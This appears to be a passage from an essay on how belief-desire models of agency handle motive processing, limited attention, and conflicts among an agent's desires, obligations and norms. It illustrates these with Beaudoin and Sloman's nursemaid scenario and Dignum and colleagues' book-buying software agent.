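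A motivation adds more than a hidden desire would, because it can explain many goals and predict when they will appear. But those goals still depend on the designer, who chooses the motivations, the possible goals and the function that measures how well a goal serves a motivation. Davis and Gwatkin's robot has a similar limit, because its "attitude", such as attacking or defending in a football game, is a list of goals that only a person can change, and only while the robot isn't running.

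An agent with many motives must also decide which ones to think about. Davidson pointed out that a person can want something and believe that an action is the best way to get it, yet fail to put the two together. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, suggest a mechanism that would make such failures common. They separate three properties of a motive:

- **Importance** is how much the goal matters, either in itself or as a means to something else.
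- **Urgency** is how the costs and benefits of achieving the goal depend on time. At a quarter to five, someone has fifteen minutes left to catch a five o'clock train.
- **Insistence** is a quick, rough estimate of importance and urgency, which determines whether the motive gets any attention at all.

In Beaudoin and Sloman's design, a filter blocks motives that are not insistent enough, and its threshold rises when the agent is busy with something important. They planned to test the design with a simulated nursemaid looking after robot babies. In one scenario, she is dealing with an overcrowded room when she gets a report that a baby's battery is low. She starts to consider this but is interrupted when she realises that another baby is missing. While arranging a search, she overlooks a third baby whose battery is also running down. She wants to keep that baby safe and could easily work out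 how, so adding beliefs or desires would not explain her neglect. A decision theorist could treat attention as a scarce resource and calculate how best to allocate it, but the calculation would itself take attention, so the filter has to be quick and fallible.

Beaudoin and Sloman also doubt that an agent can rank all its motives. One goal may serve a person's health and another her friendships, with no common scale on which to compare them. They argue that a common scale would make people's preferences transitive, and that people's preferences are not. A model of how people actually behave has to include cyclic preferences, even if a decision theorist could call them mistakes.

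### Obligations beside desires

*From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg) extends the BDI model to agents that deal with one another. An agent forms goals from its own desires, from *obligations* to particular agents, and from *norms*, which are the standing rules of a group. Its desires may conflict, just as someone may want to spend time with her family and want to finish a paper without wanting to do both at once. But the agent must be able to achieve all its goals together.

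In their main example, a software agent is trying to buy one copy of a book for its owner, who can spend at most $50. Through bad luck, it commits to buying from three sellers: Amazon for $40, eBay for $35 and a broker called El Cheapo for $28. Cancelling with Amazon costs $10. Failing to pay on eBay damages the agent's public reputation. Letting El Cheapo down annoys the broker somewhat, but nobody else will hear about it.

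The agent wants to spend as little as possible. Paying only El Cheapo would cost $38 including the cancellation fee, compared with $40 for Amazon and $45 for eBay, so its desire favours El Cheapo. It ranks its obligations by the penalties for breaking them, which puts Amazon first. Its norms give priority to public commitments, which favours eBay.

Dignum and colleagues propose that the agent should choose whichever option at least two of the three sources (desires, obligations and norms) support. This rule gives no answer here because each source supports a different seller. If Amazon then agrees to waive its fee, the most serious remaining penalty is losing reputation on eBay, so obligations and norms both support eBay. The agent adopts the goal of paying $35 there, even though it would rather pay El Cheapo $28.

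Comparing the sellers two at a time would not have settled the original conflict. Suppose the full rankings, from best to worst, were as follows.

| Source | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | El Cheapo | Amazon | eBay |
| Obligations | Amazon | eBay | El Cheapo |
| Norms | eBay | El Cheapo | Amazon |

Of the three sources of preference (obligations, norms and desires), two prefer El Cheapo to Amazon, two prefer Amazon to eBay, and two prefer eBay to El Cheapo, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method of combining rankings can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single ranking dictates the result. Dignum and colleagues note that a designer can give up that condition by always putting one source first. The agent is "dutiful" if that source is obligations, "social"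 if it is norms, and "hedonistic" if it is desires. A designer could instead convert all three sources into utilities, but they think fixed weights would be too rigid, because an obligation to someone may matter more as the agent comes to know and trust them.

A Humean can treat an obligation as a belief about what one owes, combined with a desire to pay what one owes or to avoid the penalty. If a seller releases the agent from its promise to pay, the belief changes and the motive to pay should disappear, although the general desire to keep promises remains. A Humean can therefore account for obligations, but a single utility for each outcome would not show whether the agent doesn't want to pay or no longer has to. A program that has to respond to being released from a promise needs to store what it owes separately from those utilities.

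The table brings together what each of these cases would require.

| Phenomenon | Can further beliefs or desires absorb it? | What a formal model would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Deviant causal chains | No | A condition on how beliefs and desires produce a movement, such as guidance by feedback |
| Identifying with a desire | Largely | Desires about the agent's own desires, or policies about which desires to count |
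| Weakness of will | Partly | Desires whose strength depends on delay, and a separate record of what the agent judges best |
| Acts done from emotion | Only by adding a desire for the act itself | Emotions that produce new desires |
| Fear on a safe walkway | No | A response to appearances that contrary beliefs don't switch off |
| Hope, disappointment and similar feelings | Largely, as effects of beliefs and desires | A comparison of new beliefs with old beliefs and with desires |
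| The origin of goals | Only by moving the question back | Standing motivations, and an account of where they come from |
| Neglect of important goals | No | Limited attention, and a quick way to decide what may interrupt it |
| Obligations | Yes, if the agent wants to meet them | A record of what the agent owes to whom, and a rule for conflicts |
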